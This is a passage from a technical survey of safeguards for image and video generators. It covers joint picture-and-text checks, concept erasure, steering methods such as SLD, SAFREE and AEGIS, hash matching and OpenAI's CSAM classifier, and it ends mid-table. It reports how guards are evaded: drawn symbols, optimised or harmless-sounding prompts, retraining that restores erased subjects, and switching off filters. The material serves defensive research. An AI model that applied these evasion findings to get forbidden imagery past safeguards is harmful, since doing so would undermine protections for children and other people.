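A service can also extract any text from an uploaded picture and check it as if the user had typed it. This does little against instructions that contain no words. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a guard of this kind rejected 78.2% of forbidden edits when they were written out in the picture, but only 4.1% when they were conveyed by drawn symbols.

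Some instructions will get through, so it makes sense to limit what a manipulated model can do. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI uses a safeguard called Safe Url in its chat agents. If an agent tries to send conversation data to a third party, the software either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. An image service could similarly let its language model read web pages but not send messages or open private files. That would protect the user's data, but a planted instruction could still put a balloon over the castle, because the service has to be able to draw things.

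### Judging the picture and the request together

Many services first built their safety checks for text, and this still affects how they treat uploaded pictures. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 660 pictures, half of them harmful, with the same nine general editing instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, while others asked the editor to hide or soften harmful content, or to add or emphasise it. Because the instructions were the same for every picture, any difference in refusals between harmful and harmless pictures must come from the pictures. The researchers did not disguise the requests.

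| Uploaded picture | Instruction | Gemini refused | GPT refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Harmless | hide or soften harm | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Harmless | add or emphasise harm | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Harmful | neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harmful | hide or soften harm | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful | add or emphasise harm | 87.3% | 81.7% |

The picture made almost no difference to whether the editors accepted a harmful instruction. Both editors accepted more than three quarters of the harmful pictures when the instruction was neutral. They also refused about a fifth of the requests to blur or soften a harmful picture, which would have made it safer.

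Accepting a harmful picture for editing is not always a mistake. Brightening a news photograph of a battle creates no new harm, but improving the quality of a hateful image could help it spread. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the right response depends on the service and its policy. Refusing to blur something is harder to defend.

Sexual pictures were an exception, with the GPT editor accepting only 14.8% of requests involving them, compared with 60.4% for the harmless pictures in the same category. It accepted 68.1% of requests involving hateful pictures, slightly more than the 65.9% for their harmless counterparts. Yang and colleagues suggest that well-developed nudity classifiers explain the difference. Hate and political deception depend more on context, so a classifier given only the picture has less information to use.

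The refusal rates for harmless pictures are probably higher than most users experience, since many of those pictures touched on risky themes. On 200 everyday photographs, Gemini refused 3.6% of harmless edits and GPT refused 0.7%. The test also used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, which are not the companies' strongest image models. The safeguards OpenAI lists for ChatGPT Images 2.5 include analysing pictures and prompts together to counter malicious edits.

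Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, show how such a combined check can work for video generators. CLIP turns the picture and the sentence into embeddings, and cross-attention adjusts each in light of the other, giving $h_{img}$ and $h_{txt}$. A small network then decides how much weight each should have, and the check combines them as

$h = W[\omega_{img} h_{img};\ \omega_{txt} h_{txt}]$

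where the $\omega$ terms are the weights, the semicolon means that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end, and $W$ is a trained matrix. The check scores $h$ against 200 unsafe concepts and flags the request if the highest score passes a threshold. Because the weights change with each request, a harmful picture can count heavily even when the sentence is bland.

ConceptGuard correctly classified 94.4% of cases in which a harmful picture came with a harmless sentence, compared with 83.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general-purpose vision-language model. A pair of separate text and image checks, either of which could block the request, scored 77.3%. ConceptGuard also scored highest on a second benchmark that it had not been trained on.

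VPA-Guard, the defence that Sun and colleagues built for video generators, has a library of 42 known attacks, each with an explanation of how it works. For each request, it finds the attacks with the most similar combination of picture and text and adds them to the video model's instructions as warnings. If an attack still succeeds, a vision-language model analyses the failure and writes a new entry for the library.

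This reduced the share of successful attack attempts from 74.8% to 42.2% for Veo 3.1 and from 100% to 50.2% for Wan 2.7. However, Veo's rate rose from 67.6% to 73.5% for attacks in which the marks directed the camera. With the defence on, Veo also refused seven of 45 harmless requests (15.6%), though the sample was small.

An editor can also use its own language model to review the picture and text before it starts editing. In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that one open editor accepted 66.9% of 1,054 forbidden visual requests with this review, down from 100% without it.

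Stricter joint checks can make an editor nearly useless by rejecting harmless edits too. The most effective one that Ye and colleagues tested rejected 93.1% of forbidden edits but accepted only 11 of 100 harmless ones. With looser criteria, it accepted 60 of the harmless edits but rejected only 66.8% of the forbidden ones.

Better training data may help. *ProGuard* (2025), a guard model for text, images and combinations of the two, was trained on 87,000 examples balanced across these three kinds of input to keep it from relying too heavily on one.

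### When a harmless picture and a harmless sentence make a forbidden video

In ConceptGuard's unsafe test cases, there was always something wrong with the picture, the sentence or both. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines video requests in which each part may be harmless on its own. For example, a photograph of two rival politicians and a request for two people to hug are each harmless, but combining them breaks the rule because it produces a realistic video of an event that never happened.

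Making the separate checks more accurate would not solve this. The service should presumably allow a slow zoom on the two politicians, so the image check has to pass their photograph. It should also allow a hug between the couple in a wedding picture, so the text check has to pass the sentence asking for it. A request to show the politicians hugging combines that photograph with that sentence, so it passes both checks. To stop it, the service must either refuse one of the harmless requests or judge the picture and sentence together.

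SafeGen-Bench contains 392 pairs of starting pictures and sentences in ten categories, including violence, privacy, copyright and misinformation. The researchers had GPT-4 write captions for suitable scenes, used CLIP to search for matching pictures in sources such as ImageNet and YouTube, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. For each picture, GPT-4o then wrote a sentence that would lead to a violation, and the researchers revised the results. Violence, discrimination and illegal activity often involve more than one person, so for these categories the researchers also cut people out of separate photographs and placed them on a shared background.

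The researchers tested Llama Guard on the sentences and LLaVA-Guard, an image classifier, on the pictures. In seven of the ten categories, guards that checked only one input failed about 80% of the time. Both guards did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the text guard outperformed the image guard because the sentence more often stated the harm. But the text guard still stopped only 35% of the self-harm requests, and none of the misinformation requests.

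Some of this weakness may be specific to Llama Guard, which was built for chat. A later version flagged nothing in JailbreakDiffBench. The benchmark also mixes pairs whose parts are each harmless with pairs whose sentences are openly harmful, so its overall figures don't isolate the problem of harmless parts that become harmful when combined.

The test also covered five video generators, with GPT-4o scoring frames from their clips for unsafe content. Average scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for the open model CogVideoX. Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest average score for following the sentence and producing a good video, so it may seem safer partly because it fails to do what the user asked.

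The generators date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well score differently. But a newer text guard would still have trouble with the pictures of politicians, because a request for a hug doesn't show who is in the picture.

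## Changing the model or steering it while it draws

The checks described so far don't change the generator, so if a disguised request for a dragon gets past them, the generator draws a dragon. A developer can also make the generator less likely to draw one by removing dragons from its training pictures, editing its weights after training, or steering each image away from dragons while it forms. These methods can work on prompts that never mention the subject, where text checks are weakest, but they can also spoil acceptable pictures.

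### Filtering the training data

A model trained without images of a subject should draw that subject badly, if at all. Developers have the strongest reason to exclude child sexual abuse material from training data. Removing the illegal images alone is not enough, because generators can combine subjects they learned separately. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these recommendations.

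Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from training data prevents a generator from producing such material. They compared more than 20 automatic detection methods, and the best found 94% of the children. In a dataset of billions of pictures, missing 6% would leave millions of pictures of children. They then trained generators on filtered data and measured how hard it was to obtain a picture of a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute chosen for legal and ethical reasons.

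Filtering made this harder, but only by a few attempts. Further training on pictures of children removed most of that difficulty, and it could restore a model's ability to depict children even if the filter had removed every picture of them. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to models with published weights. The filtered models were also worse at producing legitimate pictures of playgrounds, and of young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

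Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and training the model took 150,000 hours of GPU time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran the 4,703 I2P prompts through the model. A detector found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 from the unfiltered version 1.4. In later tests in *PromptSafe*, version 2.1 produced fewer unsafe images than version 1.4 on sexual prompts (49% against 73%) but more on violent ones (34% against 28%). Filtering out one subject evidently does little to reduce others, and each new rule would need another training run.

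### Erasing a subject from a trained model

Concept erasure changes a model after it has been trained. One standard method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), comes from the 2023 paper by Gandikota and colleagues. It needs only the name of the subject to be erased and no example images.

Stable Diffusion works by predicting the noise in a latent, so that the software can subtract some of it at each step. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the original model's prediction with an empty prompt, and $\epsilon_c$ its prediction when the prompt names the subject $c$, such as "dragon". ESD trains a copy of the model so that its own prediction for "dragon" approaches

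$\epsilon_0 - \eta(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$

The difference in brackets is how much the word "dragon" changes the prediction. The minus sign reverses that change, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the reversal. In each training step, the copy partly draws a dragon. The unchanged original then predicts the noise with and without the word, and the training software adjusts the copy towards the target. ESD takes 1,000 of these steps, a tiny fraction of the original training.

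The result depends on which weights the developer adjusts. Changing only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, limits the effect to prompts that name the subject. That suits an artist's style, which users usually request by name. Changing the other layers removes the subject even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which is better suited to removing nudity. When Gandikota and colleagues used this broader version on Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

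They argued that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights, which made the weights "safe to distribute". Later tests do not support this. *M-ErasureBench*, a benchmark from 2025, measured how often an erased subject came back, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts that an attacker had optimised to recover it. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports these rates:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Optimised prompts |
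|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, nothing erased | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

UCE calculates its edit with a formula instead of training the model. Receler uses adversarial training, in which the developer looks for prompts that bring the erased subject back and trains the model to resist them too. According to *VisualErase* (2026), early methods in the field weakened the model's response to one prompt or edited the layers that connect words to the picture, while later methods edit more of the related words and train against adversarial prompts.

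Receler's good result doesn't hold for every attack. In *AEGIS*, a paper on a steering method, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 existing defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After Receler erased nudity from the model, a detector flagged 4% of images from one set of optimised prompts but 32% from another. AdvUnlearn, which applies adversarial training to the text encoder, was more consistent, with 1% to 17% of images flagged across four sets of prompts.

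AdvUnlearn also did more damage to ordinary pictures. Researchers usually measure this with two scores. The CLIP score estimates how well an image matches its prompt, so higher is better. FID measures how far the statistics of a batch of generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. FID also depends on how many images are in the batch and which ones, so scores are only comparable within one test. AdvUnlearn lowered the CLIP score from 30.85 to 28.80 and raised FID from 68.58 to 77.37.

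Some of ESD's weakness comes from the narrow range of its training prompts. The detector flagged 80% of the images ESD produced from harmless-sounding descriptions that lead to a forbidden picture. When Huang and colleagues added such prompts to its training, the figure fell to zero, and FID rose only from 69.4 to 70.5. A developer can therefore repair a known gap with little loss of average image quality. However, the retrained models often distorted innocent pictures that looked like the forbidden ones, which average scores don't fully reflect.

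Other recent work describes the same two problems. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that both trained and calculated edits can remove too little or too much, and that fixed sets of test prompts can overestimate how well an erasure holds. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks reward strong erasure and barely test whether the model can still draw similar but different things. For example, the colouring-book service would want to know whether its model could still draw lizards and dinosaurs after dragons were removed. *Bi-Erasing* (2025) attributes excessive removal to training that only pushes the model away from a subject, and adds reference pictures to make the change more precise.

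Most of these results come from old versions of Stable Diffusion, and the few on newer generators are less encouraging. On FLUX.1, Huang and colleagues tested EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for flow models. The rate of flagged nudity stayed at 37% for direct prompts and fell only from 85% to 81% for harmless-sounding ones.

*Obliviate* (2026) extends erasure to autoregressive generators, the type OpenAI described in 2025. It also trains the model towards a target that pushes its output away from the subject, and the strength of the push can be adjusted. In the Liquid generator, moderate strength removed much of the unwanted content while keeping FID close to the original model's. In Emu3-Gen, stronger settings removed more but sharply reduced image quality. A setting that works in one generator may therefore work poorly in another.

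### Safe Latent Diffusion and its third pass

Steering adjusts the model's predictions while it draws, without changing its weights. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard early method, SLD, which builds on the way Stable Diffusion already follows prompts.

At each denoising step, the model normally makes two predictions, $\epsilon_0$ with an empty prompt and $\epsilon_p$ with the user's prompt. The software then exaggerates the difference between them:

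$\epsilon_0 + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0)$

where $s_g$ is the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. SLD adds a prediction $\epsilon_S$, made from a written description of forbidden content, and subtracts a correction $\gamma$:

$\epsilon_0 + s_g(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_0 - \gamma)$, with $\gamma = \mu(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_0)$

The correction points away from the forbidden content. The factor $\mu$ limits the correction to the parts of the latent where the user's prompt appears to lead towards that content. $\mu$ is zero wherever $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S$ exceeds a chosen threshold, and elsewhere it grows with the size of the difference, up to a cap. The software can also wait several steps before applying the correction, so that the overall composition forms first.

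A list of words, such as "violence" and "nudity", defines the forbidden content, and an operator can edit it at any time. The researchers suggest four strengths, because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different levels of protection. In their examples, the medium setting tended to put a naked figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings in something closer to a dress.

On I2P, SLD reduced the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 29% at its weakest setting and 9% at its strongest. Some of the remaining 9% may be harmless, since the detectors' false-positive rate was about as high. FID rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at the strongest setting, which suggests some loss of quality. But the loss may not have bothered people much, since those who compared the images rated the SLD version as equal or better about 63% of the time.

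SLD also helped users who had asked for nothing sexual. Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion prompts made of a country's name and the word "body". Across 50 countries, 35% of the pictures showed nudity, and for Japan over 75% did. With SLD, the average fell to about 9% and Japan's to 12%. A prompt check could prevent this nudity only by blocking the harmless requests, whereas steering can still give the user a picture.

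The extra computing follows from the formula. Suppose that generation takes $N$ steps, that one pass through the denoising network costs $d$, and that everything else, such as encoding the prompt and decoding the picture, costs $e$. Ordinary guidance needs two passes per step and SLD needs three, so the cost rises by a factor of

$\frac{3Nd + e}{2Nd + e}$

Since $e$ is usually small, this is about 1.5, or 50% more computing. The weakest setting could need less. It doesn't apply the correction in the first 15 steps and carries nothing over from them, so the software could skip the third pass in those steps. A 50-step run would then take 135 passes, compared with 100 without the correction. The medium and strong settings accumulate the correction before they start applying it, so they need the third pass from the start.

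Distilled models, which developers have trained to imitate a slower model, often need only one pass per step. SLD would still need three predictions, so the factor becomes

$\frac{3Nd + e}{Nd + e}$

which approaches 3 when $e$ is small. A service can run the passes side by side to shorten the user's wait, but the computing still has to be done.

Measured times vary more than the formula suggests. Huang and colleagues recorded 3.11 seconds per image without SLD and 4.39 with it, a 41% increase that fits the formula well. *PromptSafe* reports a rise from 0.58 to 2.26 seconds, nearly four times as long. One additional pass can't account for that, so the software was probably less well optimised for SLD.

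### SAFREE and PromptSafe: changing the prompt's embedding

Another way to steer is to change the embedding that the generator receives. SAFREE, by Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, does this without any training. The operator writes a list of phrases for the forbidden subject, and the text encoder turns each into a column of numbers. Together the columns form a matrix $C$, which defines an unsafe region, or subspace, of the embedding space. The method then works as follows:

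1. For each token in the prompt, the software averages the embeddings of all the other tokens and measures how far that average lies from the unsafe subspace.
2. If leaving out a token moves the prompt noticeably further away, that token was pulling it towards the forbidden subject, and the software marks it.
3. The software replaces the embedding $p$ of each marked token with $P_I(I - P_C)p$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, so $I - P_C$ removes the part of $p$ that lies in the unsafe subspace. $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space of the original prompt, so that it still makes sense to the generator.
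4. The generator uses the altered embedding for some of the denoising steps and the original for the rest. The number depends on how much the projection changed the prompt.

The matrix $P_C$ is given by the standard formula $C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$, so adding a forbidden subject requires only a few new phrases. SAFREE also weakens related features in the image as it forms, and Yoon and colleagues apply it to video generators too. Across five collections of prompts, it reduced unsafe content by 22% compared with other methods that need no training.

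Like other methods based on the prompt's embedding, SAFREE works less well on harmless-sounding prompts. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it lowered flagged nudity from 45% to 13% for direct prompts, but only from 98% to 44% for harmless-sounding ones and from 94% to 77% for one set of optimised prompts. Image quality barely changed. Generation took 4.43 seconds, 42% longer than without protection.

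*PromptSafe* adds something to the prompt instead. Its researchers had a language model rewrite 572 unsafe prompts into safe ones with a similar meaning. They then trained a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that acts like an extra word but matches no real one. Let $\epsilon_u$ and $\epsilon_s$ be the noise predictions for an unsafe prompt and its safe rewrite, and $\tilde{\epsilon}_u$ the prediction for the unsafe prompt with the soft prompt in front. Training minimises

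$\max(0,\ \|\tilde{\epsilon}_u - \epsilon_s\|^2 - \|\tilde{\epsilon}_u - \epsilon_u\|^2 + M)$

This pulls the protected prediction towards the safe picture and away from the unsafe one, until it is closer to the safe one by the margin $M$. Another training term keeps the soft prompt from changing the results of safe prompts.

When the service is running, a classifier scores the user's prompt from 0 to 1 and multiplies the soft prompt by that score, so almost none of it is applied to a harmless prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average share of unsafe images fell from 38.19% to 2.36%, while the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell only from 26.56 to 26.30. Generation still took 0.58 seconds because the number of passes stayed the same.

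The results depend heavily on the balance between the two training terms, safety and preserving safe prompts. In one series of tests on sexual prompts, giving most weight to safety reduced unsafe images to 1%, but the CLIP score fell sharply, to about 20. With most weight on preserving safe prompts, the CLIP score was 26.33 and 66.5% of the images were unsafe.

The attack on the classifier described earlier raised the share of unsafe images from 6.25% to 11% and worsened the images for ordinary prompts. The soft prompt transfers well between models with the same text encoder but less well to others, so a developer who changes the encoder will probably need to train a new soft prompt.

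### Prompt projection: changing only what needs changing

Steering methods that act on every request put ordinary pictures at risk for the sake of a few forbidden ones. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, show which part of this trade-off is unavoidable. For a prompt $c$, let $u^*(c)$ be the average unsafety of the original model's images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $u(c)$ the average after adding a safeguard. Then

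$u(c) \geq u^*(c) - \mathrm{TV}(c)$

where $\mathrm{TV}(c)$, the total variation distance, measures how much the safeguard has changed the range of pictures that the prompt produces. It runs from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap.

If a prompt produces a forbidden picture half the time and the operator wants to cut that to 4%, the distance has to be at least 0.46. For a prompt that never produces one, the formula requires no change. Damage to ordinary images therefore comes from methods that act on every prompt, and a more selective method could in principle avoid it.

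The method built on this idea combines rewriting with an output check and leaves the generator as it is. A language model proposes 16 small rewrites of a risky prompt, and the software picks the one with the lowest score

$d(c, c') + \alpha \max(0,\ \hat{u}(c') - \tau)$

Here $d$ measures how far the rewrite $c'$ has moved from the original meaning, $\hat{u}$ is the language model's estimate of the risk, $\tau$ is the risk the operator will accept, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The software can repeat this up to three times. The generator then draws the picture, and a vision-language model inspects it. If the picture fails, the process starts again.

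With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of inappropriate images on the main set of harmful prompts fell from 51% to 4%. Four existing kinds of attack raised it to at most 6%, though none was designed for this defence. Scores for ordinary captions hardly changed. FID went from 32.34 to 32.46 and the CLIP score from 33.42 to 33.36, and 97.7% of the captions were left unchanged. In the same comparison, the share of inappropriate images was 9% with SAFREE and 27% with SLD, both with somewhat worse image quality. SAFREE's FID was 37.87, a clearer loss than Huang and colleagues found with different images.

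Much of the method's success is probably due to the final inspection. It is strict, passing only 4.4% of 1,000 images generated from harmful prompts that had not been rewritten, although the detectors used for scoring flagged only about half of such images. But the published procedure returns the last image even if every attempt has failed the inspection. A commercial service would presumably refuse instead.

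The whole process, including drawing, took 0.38 to 0.58 seconds per prompt on powerful hardware, depending on the generator. Lee and colleagues don't report the time without protection, so the overhead is unknown.

### AEGIS: steering a few attention heads

AEGIS works inside the network during image generation. Each attention layer has several parallel units, called heads, which pass different information to the forming image. Huang and colleagues compared activity in the heads for openly violent prompts, harmless-sounding prompts that also lead to violent images, and truly harmless prompts. The disguised prompts looked much like the harmless ones in the early denoising steps, but moved closer to the openly violent ones in the middle steps.

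The 10% of heads that contributed most to this change accounted for nearly 70% of the measured importance. Finding these heads required a simple statistical model and 120 example prompts for each forbidden subject, but no training of the generator.

AEGIS then adjusts only those heads. Let $v$ be a head's output and $a$ its output for a reference prompt that openly describes the forbidden subject. The new output is

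$v - \alpha\,\omega\,\|v\|\,\hat{a}$, with $\omega = \min(1, \max(0, \cos(v, a)/\beta))$

where $\hat{a}$ is the direction of $a$, $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\beta$ the point at which the correction reaches full force. If the output has nothing in common with the reference, $\omega$ is zero and the head works as usual. If the similarity is half of $\beta$, the correction runs at half strength. This should spare pictures with only a passing resemblance to the forbidden subject, such as someone chopping tomatoes.

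The table gives the results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The middle columns show the share of generated images that a detector flagged. Optimised prompts have two figures because there were two sets of them.

| Method | Direct prompts | Optimised prompts | Harmless-sounding prompts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45% | 73%, 94% | 98% | 30.85 | 68.58 |
| ESD | 39% | 58%, 96% | 80% | 30.58 | 69.41 |
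| Receler | 8% | 32%, 4% | 20% | 30.13 | 70.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 8%, 1% | 17% | 28.80 | 77.37 |
| SLD, strong | 24% | 67%, 82% | 55% | 29.44 | 72.77 |
| SAFREE | 13% | 38%, 77% | 44% | 30.48 | 68.09 |
| AEGIS | 2% | 1%, 9% | 3% | 30.21 | 68.99 |

AEGIS has the best overall balance here. It took 3.99 seconds to generate each image, 28% longer than without the defence, and slowed generation less than SLD or SAFREE. It had an advantage on the harmless-sounding prompts because the researchers used similar prompts to find the heads, but it also did well on the other sets, which they didn't use in the search.

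A low share of flagged images means little without quality scores, because ruined images don't show nudity either. When Huang and colleagues applied the same correction to randomly chosen heads, the detector flagged at most 1% of the images, fewer than with the real method. But FID rose to 260, so the images were ruined.

AEGIS was also tested against an attacker who knew which heads it uses and optimised prompts to avoid triggering them. The attacker partly succeeded in avoiding them, but the prompts drifted from their original meaning and produced almost no forbidden pictures. This is encouraging, though it is a single attack by the defence's own designers on an old generator.

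AEGIS was much weaker on FLUX.1. It reduced flagged nudity from 37% to 13% for direct prompts, but only from 85% to 40% for harmless-sounding ones. On the harder of the two optimised sets, 48% got through. AEGIS still did better than the other defences tested on FLUX.1, including SLD, which allowed 70% for the harmless-sounding prompts. A company considering AEGIS for a current generator can expect results closer to these than to those in the table.

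### Why a company might leave the model alone

A hosted service has several reasons to put checks around a generator rather than change the model. A prompt check affects the users whose requests it flags, while a change to the model can affect every picture. Changing the model often reduces average quality only slightly, but the damage tends to fall on subjects close to the forbidden one. Standard tests use ordinary photo captions and can miss this damage, so a company would have to check for it itself.

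These methods also make updates harder. An operator can often move a separate prompt check to a new generator with little work, although it still needs testing. But the operator has to repeat erasure on the new weights, find new heads for AEGIS, and possibly get a new soft prompt for *PromptSafe*. These procedures take little compute compared with training a generator. Testing the altered model again, both for forbidden pictures and for damage to permitted ones, probably takes more effort than running them.

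Rules may also change from one week to the next. Editing the text used by SLD or SAFREE is about as easy as adding a name to a word list. Erasing another subject requires more training and testing, and filtering it out of the data means retraining the model from scratch. If a service relaxes a rule, as OpenAI did for adult public figures, an erased subject is hard to restore without returning to an older version of the model.

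Many rules also depend on context, which erasure can't take into account. A history teacher may have a good reason to ask for a hateful symbol, but a model that has lost the symbol can't draw it for anyone. Schramowski and colleagues similarly object to filtering the training data too thoroughly. SLD uses what the model has learned about forbidden content to steer away from it, so removing that knowledge could weaken the steering. However, they found that SLD worked even better on the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 than on version 1.4, so moderate filtering and steering can be combined.

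Defenders of changing the model reply that only this kind of protection stays in place when the weights are released openly. Stability AI shipped the first Stable Diffusion with an image filter, and users switched it off. This argument applies to data filtering and erasure, but not to SLD, SAFREE, AEGIS or prompt projection, which are separate software that users can leave out just as easily.

Retraining can undo even those two. Creţu and colleagues found that it can teach a model a subject the model had never seen, and restoring one that was learned and then erased is unlikely to be harder. Erasure can still keep people from getting forbidden pictures by accident, and it makes them somewhat harder to get on purpose. It is more useful in a hosted service, where users usually can't retrain the model. An adversarially trained erasure could stop some requests that get past the service's prompt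 check, if the company accepts the effect on its other pictures.

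## Checking the image during and after generation

An output check examines the picture, so disguising the prompt doesn't help an attacker if the filter can recognise the result. A filter that recognises dragons can block a picture of one whether the user asked for it openly, described it indirectly or never wanted it.

A service can compare the finished picture with a database of known forbidden images, score it with a trained classifier, or give it to a safety reasoning model along with a written policy. Some newer filters inspect an estimate of the finished picture while the generator is still working.

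### Matching against known images

Hash matching compares an image's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with the hashes of images already identified as forbidden. An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so image services use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A typical method shrinks the picture to a small greyscale version, measures the broad pattern of light and dark, and records it as a string of bits.

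Let $h(x)$ be the hash of a new image and $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ the hashes in the database. The service reports a match if

$\min_j d(h(x), h_j) \leq k$

where $d$ counts the bits that differ and $k$ is the tolerance. Suppose a hash has 256 bits and the tolerance is 30. Two unrelated pictures will typically differ in about half their bits, or 128, so a false match is unlikely. A compressed copy of a known picture might differ in only a few.

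The service needs only the hashes, not the images, which is essential for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) because possessing it is a crime in most countries. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists tools including Meta's PDQ for images and YouTube's CSAI Match for videos. The hashes can come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that collects reports of such material. NCMEC also has a list of AI-generated CSAM.

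Hash matching is much better suited to uploads than to new pictures. ROOST, which makes Coop, a free system for reviewing and reporting flagged images, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that newly created material won't match any existing hash. A generator's output is nearly always new, so hash matching mainly stops people from uploading known abusive images for editing. In *Our Approach to Child Safety*, the video company Runway says it scans all material that users provide against hash databases and uses a classifier to look for abusive images that no database contains.

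### Image classifiers

A classifier estimates how likely it is that an image belongs to a forbidden category, even if nobody has seen that image before. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a commercial version that turns an image or video into an embedding and permanently deletes the original, so that the company doesn't store illegal material. The classifier uses the embedding to give each category a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1.

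Developers can collect training images for most content rules, but very few may lawfully hold CSAM. Some work with organisations that can provide access to real material. Others avoid the need for abusive images by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a model trained on real material can recognise abuse that the combined method misses, such as images where the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit.

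The combined method also misses more images than either detector would alone, because both have to flag an image. If each catches 90% of the relevant images and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 81%. Requiring both reduces false flags, since a picture of a clothed child or a naked adult should set off only one detector.

### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), trained with real material, and made it free to approved organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that NCMEC helped to design, train and evaluate it. The classifier also separately indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. This could help investigators set priorities, since a photograph may show a child who is still in danger.

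OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, covering its architecture, training data, tests and limitations. ROOST describes it as the first model card for any CSAM classifier. Without such information, a company has to set its threshold and plan its review staffing largely by trial and error.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new one would flag 48% fewer images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America also reports that each flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the first result. For every 100 images the old tool flagged, the new one would flag 52, with about the same number of abusive images among them, so precision (the share of flags that are correct) would rise by a factor of about 100/52, or 1.92.

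The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't establish the absolute precision, which could have risen from 5% to about 10% or from 40% to about 77%. We also can't tell from it how many abusive images both tools missed. Because the test used uploads, it is only indirect evidence of how well the classifier would check a generator's own output.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators for developers, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, which offers a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

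These figures aren't directly comparable. The figure from fal is the precision of the classifier's most confident flags, and it would presumably be lower if fal also counted doubtful ones. The figure from invideo AI could understate precision, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone after a correct flag. SafetyKit measured recall, and only for drawings and animations.

The classifier's recall also varies between groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that it flagged about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, about 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected.

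Camille François, one of the article's five authors, works at ROOST, which helped OpenAI connect the classifier to Coop. The article's praise for the model card is therefore not wholly independent, though the disparity it describes is unflattering to OpenAI. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that other companies' classifiers have similar gaps, but those companies don't publish the figures.

ROOST adds that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps, because they would need lawful access to the material. ROOST has started researching the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and OpenAI has called for shared, independent tests.

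### Why most flags can be wrong

The earlier example of a million requests showed that most of a check's refusals can be mistakes when violations are rare. To see how strongly this depends on their rarity, let $\pi$ be the share of images that break the rules, $R$ the check's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate. Then

$\text{precision} = \dfrac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1 - \pi)F}$

Suppose a check has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. If 1 in 10,000 images breaks the rules, a million images will include 100 violations, and the check will catch 95 of them. It will also flag 0.5% of the 999,900 permitted images, or about 5,000. Of its roughly 5,095 flags, 95 are correct, which is just under 2%.

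The same check gives very different results when violations are more common:

| Share of images that break the rules | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% |
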